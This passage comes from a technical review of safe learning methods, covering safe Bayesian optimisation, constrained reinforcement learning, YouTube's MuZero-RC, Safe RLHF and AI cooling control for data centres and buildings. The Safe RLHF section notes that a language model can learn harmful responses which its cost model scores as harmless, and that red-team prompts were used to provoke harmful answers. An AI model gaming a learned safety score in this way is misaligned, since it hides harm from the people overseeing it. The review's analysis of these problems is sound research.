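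In one of their examples, a system's state is multiplied by a constant a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the state settles slowly, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit, so a tiny change in a controller gain can ruin performance. L has to be enormous to cover such a sharp change. If L were 50 in the LoSBO example, the safe region would shrink from 0.5 units to 0.005, and the search would hardly move. L is still a better assumption than the norm, because an engineer can understand what L means, compare it with a simulation and explain to a colleague why it should hold. None of this is practical for the norm.

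### Estimating the norm from data

Another response is to keep the norm and estimate it during tuning. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It then averages the norms, adds an allowance for having sampled only some of the possible functions, and sets B to at least this total. The proof assumes that the average norm of such random functions is no smaller than the norm of the real function.

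The 2025 paper instead assumes that the real function's norm comes from the same random source as the norms of the generated functions. If so, the algorithm can generate 1,000 functions, discard roughly the 8 per cent with the largest norms and use the largest remaining norm. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99 per cent confidence that the probability of a run without unsafe trials is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. This guarantee still allows a fairly large risk for a machine that must never fail.

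In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low twice. The algorithm also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, and all 30 trials were safe. But the team built the artificial functions much as the algorithm builds its random ones, so the test on them could not show whether a real machine's function would resemble them. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produces such functions in nature, and that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. An engineer no longer has to guess a number but has to accept a belief about which functions are likely, which is no easier to check.

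Researchers continue to prove new theorems. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles more kinds of measurement noise but still assumes a known norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) calculates uncertainty differently and proves safety for each trial, again starting from settings known to be safe.

### The European XFEL and industry

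The European XFEL in Germany, another X-ray laser, needs extremely precise timing along 3.4 kilometres of equipment. A network of lasers distributes the timing signal, and simple controllers keep the lasers and links in step. Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues developed a safe method to tune those controllers quickly, because machine time is very expensive (*A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System*, 2023). They applied it to the XFEL's system only in simulation and ran the physical experiment on a smaller laboratory system. The work is therefore a laboratory demonstration. It also belongs at the level "method used without its guarantee", because there is no public evidence that the model's assumptions hold on that equipment.

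Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real hardware. Of these, 57 used the plain method without safety constraints or other extensions, and 26 used laboratory demonstrators such as pendulums and quadrotors. Safe variants have tuned quadrotors, a rotating drive and legged robots. Most practical applications still use a constant β, two years after the criticism by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues. The review also cites a 2019 experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues in which a badly chosen Gaussian-process model led to safety violations.

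Industrial examples often use a different method. The engine calibration in the review, by Tang and colleagues, balanced several objectives and did not use safe Bayesian optimisation. A study on a computer-controlled machine tool used constrained Bayesian optimisation, which requires the final setting to respect the limits but allows violations during the search. This is often reasonable, since a bad trial on a machine tool may only spoil a part, and the search can go faster if some violations are allowed.

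The most promising industrial case is in cars, where Menn and colleagues used a Lipschitz-based method to tune a controller that keeps a vehicle on its path. The review counts this among the cases with practical benefits beyond the laboratory because it reduces the time and expertise needed to adapt a controller to a new vehicle. Stenger and colleagues caution that finding a reliable L is not trivial in practice, so this case gets the same grade as the accelerators. A manufacturer could raise the grade by publishing evidence for L and for the noise limit on a particular vehicle, which is much more feasible than bounding a norm.

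## Constrained reinforcement learning, from benchmarks to video compression and language models

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a whole policy, often a neural network with thousands or billions of parameters, to keep its average cost within a limit. This is harder than safe Bayesian optimisation, which adjusts a handful of settings. Researchers have had more success in training constrained policies than in proving anything about them. YouTube's video compression, for instance, has used a policy that grew out of this research, but no safety theorem covers the method used to train it.

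### A price on cost

The Lagrangian method is the formal version of the adjustable cost penalty described in the first section. Let J_R be a policy's average total reward, J_C its average total cost and d the limit. The method looks for a policy π and a price λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

In practice the learner alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then updates the price:

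λ_new = max(0, λ + α (J_C − d))

Here α sets how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and α is 0.01. A policy that averages 45 unsafe steps raises the multiplier by 0.2, and one that averages 15 lowers it by 0.1. If the multiplier settles, the average number of unsafe steps is either at the limit or, if the multiplier is zero, possibly below it.

The designer sets a safety limit, and the algorithm works out how large a penalty is needed to meet it. This is useful because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, where a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle but penalized for leaving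 a narrower safe zone. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot went outside the zone far too much, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

However, the penalty weight rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. On the same task, a Lagrangian learner stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The quantity being limited then rose sharply because the penalty weight could not increase fast enough. Starting with a very high weight of 1,000 prevented violations on simpler tasks but could also reduce the reward substantially. The method therefore offers only an eventual guarantee that the policy will stay within its limit.

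### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to say something about every update. From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

J_C(π_k) + predicted change in cost ≤ d  and  D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. CPO makes its predictions from the current policy's trials, so they are reliable only for similar policies, and δ keeps the new policy close to the old one. The theorem bounds the damage if a prediction is wrong:

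J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

γ is the discount factor. To find ε, take one action from the new policy and then return to the old one, and calculate how much this changes the expected cost. ε is the largest such change, up or down, in any state.

Even in theory, then, an update may exceed the limit, and the permitted excess can be very large. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.99. A policy that is unsafe at every step then has a total discounted cost of 100. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows an excess of 140, which is more than any policy could reach, so it rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one were safe. But its steps would be too small to be practical, so they offer CPO as an approximation.

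The code departs further from the theorem:

- It replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations and D with a quadratic one, because the exact problem is too expensive to solve for a neural network.
- It estimates all these quantities from a finite batch of trials, whereas the theorem uses their true averages.
- It shortens any step that appears to break a condition, but it checks the conditions with the same estimates.
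- If the policy is over the limit and no permitted update would bring it back, the code takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

To leave a margin for these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a cost in most of their experiments equal to a learned model's estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. CPO then stayed close to its limit on simulated tasks with a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, and did so more consistently than the Lagrangian method. This is good evidence that the approximations did little harm on those tasks.

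Later researchers do not treat CPO's theorem as a guarantee in practice. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) write that methods of this type give no formal assurance that an update is safe, even late in training. Their own method bounds expected cost throughout training, but the bound depends on how accurately a neural network has learned to predict cost.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most exploration by training a policy on recorded data. They then adjust only the policy's target reward and cost, using Gaussian processes much as SafeOpt does. They prove that the method is safe with high probability, assuming that the system responds almost deterministically and that the recorded data include outcomes like the targets.

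### Two benchmarks

Researchers had been testing these algorithms on different tasks, which made their results hard to compare. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a common set of 18 simulated tasks with separate rewards and costs. It randomises the layout in every episode so that a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues proposed judging algorithms partly by their average cost over all of training, so that violations during training count even if the final policy is safe.

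CPO did poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods, even though it has a stronger theorem and they have no guarantee until they converge. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, who had led the work on CPO, called its poor performance surprising.

More recently, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods and one ordinary method on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It counted a final policy as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows five of the methods. A "win" means the highest reward among the safe policies on one of the 24 combinations of task and level.

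| Method | How it handles cost | Safe, out of 24 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian price | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the size of each update, like CPO | 20 | 6 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the safest, but it rarely earned the most reward. Tomilin and colleagues did not test CPO itself. Ordinary tuning also mattered a lot. On a block-pushing task, changing one general setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

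The standard for calling a policy "safe" is lenient here. On tasks that assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, a policy can take 24 unsafe steps in every episode and still pass. Most of the tests gave the robot exact readings of its own body and surroundings. When it received camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, and the cost limit became harder to meet on the other three. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore works tolerably well in simulators with good sensors, but these results are a poor basis for trusting it on a robot that relies on cameras.

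### Compressing YouTube videos

One of the best-documented industrial cases of constrained reinforcement learning is video compression. YouTube widely uses the VP9 video format, and the open-source program libvpx compresses videos into it. For each frame, libvpx chooses a number from 0 to 255, called the quantisation parameter. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more bits. The user sets a target bitrate for the whole video, so libvpx has to divide a limited number of bits among the frames. If it uses too many on a quiet opening, too few remain for fast action at the end.

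*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) formulates this problem as a CMDP. The action is the quantisation parameter for the next frame. The reward is the quality of the finished video, measured by PSNR, which compares the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel. The cost is the video's bitrate, and the limit is the user's target. The team, from DeepMind and Google, trained a policy with MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that had mastered chess, Go and Atari games. They named the result MuZero-RC, for "rate controller".

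The researchers expected the Lagrangian method to fail because no single Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the bitrate constraint, suits every video. A person talking in front of a still background is easier to compress than a sports clip. With 20,000 training videos and five target bitrates, the method might need up to 100,000 separate multipliers. A stable version took repeated tuning and still needed 256 per cent more bits than libvpx for the same PSNR. It exceeded the target bitrate by more than 5 per cent in about a quarter of tests, and in most of the others it left many of the allowed bits unused.

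The team replaced the price with what they call self-competition. During training, the software keeps a running average of the quality and the overshoot for each pair of video and target. It then scores every new attempt as a win (+1) or a loss (−1):

- If the new attempt or the running average is over the target, the attempt wins if its overshoot is no higher than the average.
- If both are within the target, the attempt wins if its quality is at least as good as the average.

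Suppose earlier attempts to encode a video overshot a target of 512 kilobits per second by an average of 10 kilobits per second. A new attempt that overshoots by 4 wins even if the picture is worse. Once the average is within the target, a new attempt must also stay within the target and match the average quality to win. The standard rises as the policy improves, and hard videos need no special treatment because each attempt is compared only with earlier attempts at the same video.

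The table gives the results on 3,062 five-second clips, each compressed at nine target bitrates. An "augmented" version of MuZero-RC was also rewarded for saving bits when it could not improve the picture.

| Method | Bits used for equal PSNR, compared with libvpx | Over target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | 64.00% | 6.13% | 71.34% |
| Lagrangian | 256.37% more | 25.83% | 25.49% | 0.68% |
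| MuZero-RC | 4.72% fewer | 20.34% | 2.04% | 84.14% |
| Augmented MuZero-RC | 6.28% fewer | 16.10% | 2.25% | 70.12% |

Both versions of MuZero-RC saved bits and broke the limit much less often than the standard encoder. The savings were smaller when measured with VMAF, a metric of perceived quality, at 0.53 per cent for the basic version and 1.88 per cent for the augmented one. Part of the headline saving therefore probably comes from training the policy on PSNR.

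The policy then went into production. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4 per cent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022) reports that viewers would notice no loss of quality. DeepMind did not say how often the policy exceeded its target on live traffic.

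MuZero-RC counts as "idea borrowed". Its designers took the cost limit from the CMDP but replaced the standard solution methods with one that has no theorem about constraint violations. They show that their scoring rule matches a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier of 1 on a reformulated problem, but this result does not bound how often the policy exceeds the limit.

A measured violation rate is good enough here, mainly because a violation does little harm. A five-second clip at 512 kilobits per second takes up 320 kilobytes, and a 5 per cent overshoot adds 16 kilobytes. Mandhane and colleagues describe small violations as acceptable in practice, and the encoder YouTube already relied on exceeded its target in most tests. Violations are also easy to count, since a computer can measure the exact size of every finished file. If 2 per cent of 3,062 clips go well over the target, the statistical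 error is about a quarter of a percentage point.

Counting failures works much less well for rare disasters. A tester would need about three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. Short-video feeds can tolerate measured violations for much the same reasons as video compression, but a cooling plant can tolerate fewer because overheating can damage equipment.

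### Harmlessness as a cost

The main difficulty in applying the same approach to language models is that a computer can only estimate whether text is harmful, whereas it can measure a bitrate exactly.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A single preference can mix judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so the rater has to decide which quality matters more.

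Ray and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that researchers could learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for a language model:

1. Crowdworkers mark each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
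2. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks, giving harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.
3. The Lagrangian method trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping the cost within a limit.

The team originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, so they required only that the average cost plus an adjustable margin d be zero or less.

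This limit on the average is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the number of violations, because very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose 90 responses score −2 each and ten score +10. The average is −0.8, which satisfies the constraint with any margin up to 0.8, yet one response in ten is harmful. Mestres and colleagues' argument for turning an average limit into a probabilistic one fails here, because it requires a cost that is never negative.

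Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small research model, through three rounds of training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

Some of this improvement came from new data. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to its training data. Two comparisons are more informative about the method itself. Ordinary RLHF, which used first-round responses and a single overall preference, improved harmlessness much less. The team also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable penalty.

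### The limits of a learned cost

The constraint applies to the cost model's score, so it is only as reliable as that model. In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.62 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe. In the second and third rounds, after the attacks added new kinds of prompt, its accuracy was about 85 per cent. The human labels were uncertain too, since crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.53 per cent of the time.

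Training can make the errors worse. The language model gains reward by finding responses that are helpful and have a low cost score, including harmful ones that the cost model rates as harmless. The cost model may therefore be less accurate on the responses that training reinforces than on ordinary test responses. Dai and colleagues collected new labels in each round, which helps to correct this. The 2.45 per cent figure is also more trustworthy than an average cost score, because it comes from people rather than from the model that guided training. But it covers only single exchanges on prompts the team selected.

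Safe RLHF is a laboratory demonstration, classed here as "method used without its guarantee". Even if its Lagrangian method converged perfectly, it would limit only the average of a learned score, and nobody has bounded the difference between that score and actual harm.

Researchers have since changed the design in several ways. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that accept images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, the approach that proved very sensitive in Achiam and colleagues' robot simulations. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates its response. That paper also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence statistical guarantee. This guarantee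 is stronger, but it covers only the cost model's scores and does not correct them if the model misjudges harm.

It is unclear whether the large AI companies used constrained objectives to train their commercial models in 2025 and 2026. A separate safety score would not be enough to show that they did, because developers may still set the balance between reward and cost by hand, as Dai and colleagues say of Meta's 2023 work on Llama 2. To confirm that a company had used a constrained objective, an outsider would need to see a stated cost limit and a penalty weight that adjusted to meet it. To judge how reliable the limit was, they would also need the cost model's error rate on the finished model's own responses.

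## Cooling data centres and buildings

Temperature is easy to measure, unlike the harmfulness of a text, but a cooling controller has to choose its settings before the resulting temperature can be measured.

In a typical data centre, chillers and cooling towers produce cold water. Fan units on the server floor blow air over pipes carrying this water and into the aisles in front of the servers. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of a data centre's energy. Most sites still use simple controllers that engineers tune by hand and run cautiously, so a learning controller has room to save energy, but it is hard to test. *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had to rely on a simulator and on recorded data from a supercomputing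 centre in Singapore, because the algorithm could not be tested on a real site.

### Theory written with cooling in mind

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, named data-centre cooling as a use for their "safety layer", a filter that corrects each action of a learning policy. Most of the team worked at DeepMind. The layer relies on a neural network that has learned from past data how each command changes a measured quantity, such as a temperature, over one time step. It then solves

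minimise over a: ½‖a − a_des‖²  subject to  c + g·a ≤ C

where a_des is the policy's action, c is the present temperature, C is the limit and g holds the learned effect of each command. If only one limit matters at a time, the answer takes a few lines of code:

a = a_des − λg,  with  λ = max(0, (c + g·a_des − C) / (g·g))

Suppose the temperature is 26°C, the limit is 27°C, and the policy's action would cut a fan's speed by 10 percentage points and a valve's opening by 4. If the network predicts that each point cut adds 0.1°C, the temperature would reach 27.4°C. Then g = (−0.1, −0.1) and λ = 0.4/0.02 = 20, so the layer reduces the cuts to 8 points for the fan and 2 for the valve, which brings the predicted temperature down to 27°C.

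The paper proves that this is the smallest correction that satisfies the limits according to the learned model, but not that the model is right. If each point really adds 0.15 degrees, the corrected action heats the room to 27.5°C.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to avoid walls. It prevented every violation in ten training runs per task, while a penalty in the reward did not. But the network had first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions, each of which ended if the object crossed a limit. On a real plant, a conservative backup controller would have to take over at those moments, and the team assumes that one exists. They suggest that the layer's practical benefit may be to make the backup take over less often.

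A controller that checks only one step ahead can also miss a later violation. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a quantity with a limit of 1 starts at 0.5. One command leaves it at 0.25 on the next step, but a delayed effect then raises it to 1.125 whatever the controller does next. Dalal and colleagues argue that cooling systems respond quickly enough to be corrected within one or a few steps, if engineers set the limit with some slack.

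Lu and colleagues at Google wrote their theory for the company's data centres, and it covers whole sequences of actions. They assume that the plant follows linear equations with random noise, and that operators know one safe action, such as running the fans and water flow very high. From the data so far, the algorithm estimates the equations and calculates a distance ε from that estimate within which the true equations lie with high probability. It then draws a ball around the safe action and enlarges it as long as every sequence of actions inside it would keep the plant within its limits under every set of equations within ε of the estimate. The learner may explore freely inside the ball, which grows as more data reduce ε.

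The team found their formula for the worst case too loose to be useful and replaced it with a numerical search. The search can miss the worst case and result in a ball that is too large, so the proof no longer applies to the algorithm. They tested the algorithm only on a simplified model of one fan unit and checked only that average temperatures stayed within the limit. Even in this model, an error of more than about 2 per cent in the estimated equations left no safe action except the original one. Collecting 20,000 measurements from one real unit would take about 166 hours, although a data centre could explore with many units at once.

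Three of the same authors then helped to run a learning controller on a large Google server floor. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes the controller, which also learned linear equations by exploring, but without the ball or its probability bound. The paper does not cite the earlier theory. Every 30 seconds, the software changed each fan speed and valve by a random amount, limiting the size of each change and keeping each setting within a range that past data suggested was safe. After three hours it had a usable model.

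The controller then used model-predictive control. At each step it planned a sequence of settings, carried out the first and planned again. The fans and valves had hard limits, but the temperature had only a target, with a penalty for missing it. Lazic and colleagues estimate that the controller could save about 9 per cent of the floor's cooling cost, based on roughly a day of operation in each configuration. This field trial rates "idea borrowed", because the team used the idea of safe exploration but not the method they had tried to prove safe.

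They also trained a model on a week of ordinary operating records, 56 times as much data as the three hours of exploration. This model held temperatures and pressures less closely to their targets and cost more to run under similar conditions. The existing controllers had held the plant so steady that the records showed little about how it would respond to a changed setting. Adaptive controllers have the same difficulty when their signals lack persistent excitation.

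### Google's controller of 2018

In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. The operators learned some new practices from it but found that carrying out its advice took too much effort. By August 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

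1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
3. The software rejects actions in which it has low confidence, along with any that break the operators' limits.
4. It selects the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The control system on site checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

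The software also monitors the plant for violations and switches to a neutral state if one occurs, handing over gradually to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules can take over at any time, and operators can always override the system.

None of these safeguards involves a theorem about learning. The two checks can keep a command within a permitted range, but whether that range keeps the servers cool depends on the plant, the weather and the computing load. Google's automatic switch acts after a violation, whereas the run-time assurance used on aircraft has to act before recovery becomes impossible. Acting after a violation is reasonable if operators set the limit well below the temperature that damages equipment, because the air and water take time to heat up and a short excursion then does little harm.

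Gamble and Gao report that the energy saving grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. They measured energy used per unit of cooling and compared it with the sites' performance before AI control. Equipment and workloads can change in that time, so this comparison is weaker than one that alternates two controllers on the same plant. Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability.

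### BCOOLER's limits on commands and on the future

DeepMind and Google later tried a related controller, BCOOLER, outside Google's own buildings, working with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other was a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this system much more fully than Google has described its own. Cosmin Paduraru, a lead author, had also worked on the safety layer.

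BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on future sensor readings. A command constraint might cap a chiller's temperature setting at 42°F. BCOOLER met all 59 command constraints because it considered only commands that satisfied them, up to about 100,000 at each step.

A constraint on future readings might say that the water supply must stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. To check it, ten neural networks predicted the highest reading that would follow from each candidate command. BCOOLER kept a command only if

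μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α was set to 1. If the networks predict 44.0°F on average with a deviation of 0.6, the total is 44.6 and the command passes. With the same average and a deviation of 1.3, the total is 45.3 and BCOOLER discards it. With α = 2, it would discard both.

BCOOLER usually chose the remaining command with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. About 5 per cent of the time, it explored instead, favouring commands whose effect on energy was promising but uncertain. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 experiments a day. The team retrained the networks daily, so BCOOLER was learning on working buildings, and the filter also applied to its experiments.

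The filter satisfies the 24 constraints only if the prediction model is correct, and Luo and colleagues made manual adjustments where it was not. They say they found it "impossible to guarantee" hard limits on future readings, partly because of random influences such as the weather. They also considered penalties for violations but could not get people to put numbers on them.

Early versions of the model had a serious fault that ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal. The building's old controller had used many of the same settings throughout the historical data, so the networks could predict well without using the commands at all. A filter built on such networks cannot distinguish a safe command from an unsafe one. The standard deviation may not help either, because ten networks that all disregard a command will make similar predictions of its effect. The team wrote dozens of tests of known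 physical relationships, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and changed the networks' inputs until they responded correctly. They also dropped the old controller's data from training. Dalal and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in simulation, where one way of collecting data made the network's predictions more accurate but the safety layer worse.

Some decisions had effects well beyond the 15-minute forecast. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, the controller had to check that the others could meet the cooling demand for the next two hours. The team used hand-written rules for this decision and the learned model for quicker adjustments.

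Trane's rule-based controller remained as a fallback. It took over if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible command, and either company could switch BCOOLER off. An operator then had to switch BCOOLER back on.

To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's controller for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This is good evidence, particularly because engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trial. But the trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, so the savings over a whole year could be smaller.

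BCOOLER met the future constraints most of the time, about as often as Trane's controller did. In several of the cases where it broke them, the limits were tighter than necessary and Trane's controller broke them too.

### Writing down what the building must not do

Those unnecessary limits came from a difficulty that no theorem about learning addresses. A facility manager can easily look at a situation and say whether something is wrong, but the managers had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, in mathematical form. One rule that emerged was

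t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a measured temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of sensor readings and values that managers may change over time.

Some constraints conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no command to choose. In other cases, the team saw Trane's controller taking useful actions that BCOOLER's constraints ruled out, so they worked with Trane to relax those constraints. This evidence came from running the plant. A proof that BCOOLER satisfied the original constraints would not have shown that they were too strict, or whether they had left out a danger.

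A constraint on a sensor reading also depends on the sensor's accuracy. At one point a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main water supply, whose reading was limited to 45°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main sensor. Luo and colleagues describe this as learning to correct for miscalibration. If the main sensor had instead been reading 2°F too low, the same behaviour would have supplied water at 47°F while satisfying the written constraint.

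### Was Google's system reinforcement learning?

Rawat does not count Google's 2018 system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning and uses BCOOLER as the cooling example. Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning" for the 2018 system, and their description would also fit a program that makes predictions and searches for the best action. But Luo and colleagues, who worked for the companies that built both systems, call BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm "similar" to the one in Google's data centres. This is good evidence that Google's system also used reinforcement learning, although "similar" does not specify the details.

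The disagreement is partly about definitions. BCOOLER predicts energy use over the next 15 minutes and searches for the best command, much like ordinary prediction followed by optimisation. It counts as reinforcement learning because it explores and uses the results to improve its policy. Lazic and colleagues also describe their model-predictive controller as reinforcement learning. The label makes little difference to safety, since the filter and fallback would work the same way under either description.

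BCOOLER's grade is "idea borrowed". Its designers state the task as a constrained optimisation problem and filter out actions predicted to violate the constraints, but no theorem guarantees that future readings will satisfy them. The 59 command constraints are certain to hold, but only because the software selects from a list of permitted commands, and they would hold even if it chose at random from that list. Google's 2018 system gets the same grade, mainly because of the link that Luo and colleagues describe. Gamble and Gao's account alone would show only a resemblance to safe-learning research.

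### Simulators and recorded data

Other operators have avoided exploring on live plants. Meta (2022) warned that experimenting on a working data centre is risky because one miscalculation could cause a loss of power. The company instead built a physics-based simulator of its buildings, including their geometry, materials and cooling equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how the learner starts from real historical conditions, tries different actions in the simulator, and trains its policy on the ones that score best. Meta can also simulate conditions that have never occurred at a site and prepare a controller for a new building with no records.

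The policy controls only how much air the fans supply. A conventional building management system handles the rest. Meta reports that temperatures never went outside the permitted range in a pilot that began in 2021.

Zhan and colleagues trained a policy on historical data from a large commercial data centre in China, without using a simulator or exploring on the plant. The training discouraged the policy from choosing actions far from those in the records. The team then tested it in two server rooms during 2024. The operator first let the policy control four of 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. In the early stages, ordinary controllers on the other units could therefore compensate for a mistake.

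The policy's safety training came from a penalty in the reward, proportional to

ln(1 + e^(T − limit))

for each temperature sensor. The penalty is about 0.05 when the air is 3 degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 one degree above it. It therefore encourages the policy to keep its distance but does not forbid a violation, and a large enough energy saving could outweigh it.

Zhan and colleagues observed no violations in about 2,000 hours. If violations occur at random at a constant rate, this result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate higher than about one every 28 days. That is encouraging for a trial, but 2,000 hours is too short to show that violations would be rare over the years a data centre runs.

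The published savings from these projects are hard to compare, because each team measured a different part of the system.

| Controller | What the learner sets | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | Fans and valves on a server floor | About 9% of the floor's cooling cost | Existing local controllers |
| Google, 2018 | Cooling-system settings | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
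| BCOOLER | Chiller-plant settings | 9% and 13% of plant energy | Tuned rules on alternate days |
| Meta | Supply airflow | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | Original airflow setting |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fans and valves in two server rooms | 14–21% of air-cooling energy per unit of server energy | Existing controllers at similar loads |

Meta's 20 per cent saving applies only to the supply fans, so it may represent less energy than BCOOLER's 9 per cent saving across a whole chiller plant.

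Both the Meta controller and the one in China rate "no visible influence". Their designers took safety seriously but did not report using a safe-learning theorem or the methods built around one. They relied instead on realistic training, a narrow range of control, and a slow expansion of the policy's role.

### Cooling control in 2026

In September 2024, Meta was extending its controller to existing data centres and expected significant savings over the next couple of years. It is unclear how far that expansion has gone or whether Google's 2018 system is still running. Both systems count as having been in routine use when the companies described them, because Google's was operating at several sites and Meta's had moved beyond its pilot.

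New projects are still starting with trials. On 29 June 2026, the Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin announced a joint test of AI cooling control, according to クラウド Watch's *NTTデータとダイキン、AIによるサーバー内部の熱状態予測からデータセンターの冷却を最適化する共同検証を開始* (2026). The software predicts the thermal state inside servers and adjusts the cooling to match. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the companies hope to sell the result.

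Researchers still name safety as an obstacle. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists safety during exploration, the need for data and opaque policies among the main difficulties for reinforcement learning. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts that operators of the largest supercomputers will distrust an optimiser they cannot inspect, and favours combining learning with physical models and explicit safety checks.

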